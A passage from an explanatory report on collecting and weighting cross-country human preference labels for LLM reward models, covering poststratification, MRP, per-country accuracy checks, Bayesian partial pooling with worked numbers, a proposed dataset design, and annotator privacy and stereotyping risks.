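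Without the correction, the more the types differed, the further the models' predicted probabilities were from the true share of people who would find a tweet offensive. With it, the predictions were about as accurate as those of models trained on a representative pool. The F1 scores hardly differed, because a model can predict 55 percent instead of 70 and still give the right yes-or-no answer. This error matters for reward models because they are trained to get probabilities right. For hate speech labels, which were rare, the correction clearly helped only on tweets that divided annotators.

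Simple weights become unreliable when a group is small. Suppose country X has 100 annotators under 55, of whom 50 pick A, and five annotators aged 55 and over, who all pick A. The older group makes up 30 percent of the adult population. Weighting gives 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 65 percent for A, so five people raise the estimate 15 points above the younger group's 50 percent.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) reduces this problem in two steps:

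1. A multilevel model estimates the preference in each cell, such as women aged 55 and over with a degree. It pulls the estimates for small cells towards the overall pattern.
2. The analyst averages the cells, weighting each by its share of the population in a census.

If the model weights the overall rate of 52 percent as heavily as ten annotators, the older group's estimate falls from 100 to 68 percent. The younger group's estimate barely changes, and the country's estimate is 56 percent. A real model would determine this weight from the data.

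*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* applied multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to comparisons of 28 chatbots by 23,404 people. The study covered only the United States and the UK, partly because MRP needs census data. A developer working in 50 countries would need population figures from each country for every combination of demographic categories in the model.

MRP also assumes that the annotators in a cell resemble the other people in it. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) notes that valid conclusions depend on the choice of cells and on the model. If the English-speaking graduates who sign up in Brazil prefer different answers than other Brazilian graduates do, a cell for graduates won't correct the difference. Eckman and colleagues add that weighting removes bias only if the traits it uses are related to the labels,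 and that annotators sometimes misreport their traits.

Strongly unrepresentative samples can still give accurate estimates. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023) used social media posts and a version of MRP with an extra bias correction to estimate state votes in the 2020 US presidential election. The estimates were about as accurate as those of leading poll aggregators. They could be checked against the election result, but no country has a similar record of which AI answers its people prefer.

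The developer must also say which population the weights represent. Weighting by world population would give India about four times the influence of the United States, while weighting by the chatbot's current users might give the United States more. Statistics can't determine which is fairer. Weighting keeps minority choices in the data, unlike filling in labels by country, but the reward model still learns an average.

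### Checking whether a reward model serves some countries worse

A developer can set aside labels from each country and compare how often the finished reward model predicts them correctly. Suppose 40 annotators per country each provide ten such labels, and the model predicts about 65 percent of them correctly. If each country's 400 labels were independent, the margin of error would be 4.7 points. But the model will predict some annotators' labels better than others'. If its successes on the same annotator's labels correlate at 0.1, the margin grows to 6.4 points for each country and about 9 points for the difference between two countries. Narrowing the margin for the difference to 5 points would take about 130 annotators per country.

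A reward model can be less accurate for one country without serving that country's annotators worse. If a country's annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair of responses, even a perfect model predicts only 60 percent of their choices correctly, compared with 90 percent where annotators split 90 to 10. A better check is whether about 60 percent of a country's annotators pick response A on the pairs where the model gives it a 60 percent chance.

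The check should also cover groups within each country. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the chatbot Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Averages for the two countries would have hidden most of these differences.

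### A starting guess that the annotator's labels override

To see how partial pooling works, suppose annotators in country X choose the answer about faith, A, 60 percent of the time on average over many similar pairs. Their individual rates have a standard deviation of 0.2. If m is the average and s the standard deviation, the average is worth

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 = 0.24/0.04 − 1 = 5 labels.

The starting guess is therefore a Beta(3,2) distribution, as if a new annotator had already picked A three times and B twice. After n real labels, x of them for A, the estimate of the annotator's rate is

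(k·m + x) / (k + n)

If an annotator picks A in two of ten labels, the estimate is (3 + 2)/(5 + 10) = 0.33. If the developer ignores the country and starts from a world average of 0.5 with the same weight, the estimate is (2.5 + 2)/(5 + 10) = 0.30. After ten labels, knowing the country changes the estimate by 0.03.

The table extends this to other numbers of labels. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and an annotator's true rate, across annotators in country X.

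| Labels from the annotator | Error, own labels only | Error, starting from world average | Error, starting from country average | How far country moves the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.201 | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.009 |

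Five labels from an annotator are exactly as accurate as the country average alone. A starting guess is very useful when an annotator has given only a few labels, but a world average provides most of that benefit.

Country matters more when countries differ sharply and people within each country agree. Suppose the average in X is 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The guess now counts as much as eight labels, and the annotator who picks A twice in ten gets an estimate of 0.51 instead of 0.30. That is usually an improvement because so few people in X have a low rate, but it's unfair to those who do. If this annotator keeps picking A one time in five, the estimate takes 104 labels to fall to 0.25, compared with 35 in the earlier example. A developer could give the guess less weight when someone's early labels differ greatly from it.

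The average and the standard deviation have to come from labels by people in X, not from a national culture score. The developer also has to correct the standard deviation for chance variation in each person's labels, which a multilevel model does. Without this correction, with ten labels per person, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.245 instead of 0.2, and the guess would seem to be worth three labels instead of five.

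### A collection design that lets the question be tested

These calculations need a reliable figure for how much preference labels differ between countries, and nobody has one yet. A dataset that could supply it would have the following features:

- **An identifier for each annotator.** Without one, a developer can't tell a strict country from a few strict people who labelled a lot. NLPositionality recorded only sessions, and one person may have had several.
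- **Several labels per person, including some repeats.** According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), any dataset with several annotators per item can separate differences between items from differences between annotators, but a complete breakdown needs repeated rounds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The search was for gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't establish how common such changes are.
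- **The same items in every country.** Otherwise, a difference between countries may be a difference between questions.
- **Country of birth and of longest residence.** Current residence may reflect a recent move, and Saakyan and colleagues note that people with several nationalities may report whichever earns the most on a platform. In PRISM, cultural zones based on birth fitted safety ratings slightly better than zones based on residence. In DIVE, birth improved the fit and nationality didn't. Longest residence had a slight edge over current residence in NLPositionality, but neither was significant.
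- **A reported between-country share, with its uncertainty.** Readers could then calculate for themselves how much a country says about one annotator.

Community Alignment comes closest, and its median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. But five countries are too few to estimate the share well. If the estimate were 5 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 30 percent, even with each country's average known exactly. With 20 countries it would run from about 3 to 10 percent. (Both intervals treat the countries as a random sample with normally distributed averages.)

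A study of 20 countries could use 70,000 labels, less than a third of Community Alignment's total. Fifty annotators in each country would each label 60 pairs from a shared set of 600, then repeat ten of them a week later. Each pair would have about five annotators per country. Some bilingual annotators should see pairs in both languages, to separate the effect of language from that of country.

The analyst could then fit a multilevel model with terms for the pair, the annotator, the country, and the interaction between country and pair, which captures disagreements between countries about specific answers. To test whether country improves prediction, the analyst should hold out all the labels from some annotators and check whether the model predicts them better with the annotators' real countries than with randomly shuffled ones.

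### Privacy and stereotyping

The same records make annotators easier to identify. Twenty countries of birth, three age groups, two genders and four levels of education give 480 possible profiles. If 1,000 annotators were spread over these profiles at random, about one in eight would have a unique profile. Real annotators are unevenly spread, and adding the country of longest residence would make more of them unique. Eckman and colleagues warn that even publishing weights derived from such traits can raise confidentiality concerns.

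A starting guess based on country also risks stereotyping people, since newcomers from X would get the answer about faith until they showed that they wanted something else. In the worked example, knowing the country reduces the typical error by only 4 percent after ten labels, which seems too little to justify giving the reward model everyone's country. For a newcomer the reduction is 11 percent, but asking whether they want religious advice would probably be more informative and wouldn't require knowing where they were born.

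A developer can use annotators' countries for recruiting, weighting and checking without giving them to the reward model as input. The developer can keep the countries in a separate, restricted file and publish only broad regions with the labels. Annotators should be free to leave the country question blank. If many do, the developer loses some precision in the weights and checks but can still train on their labels.
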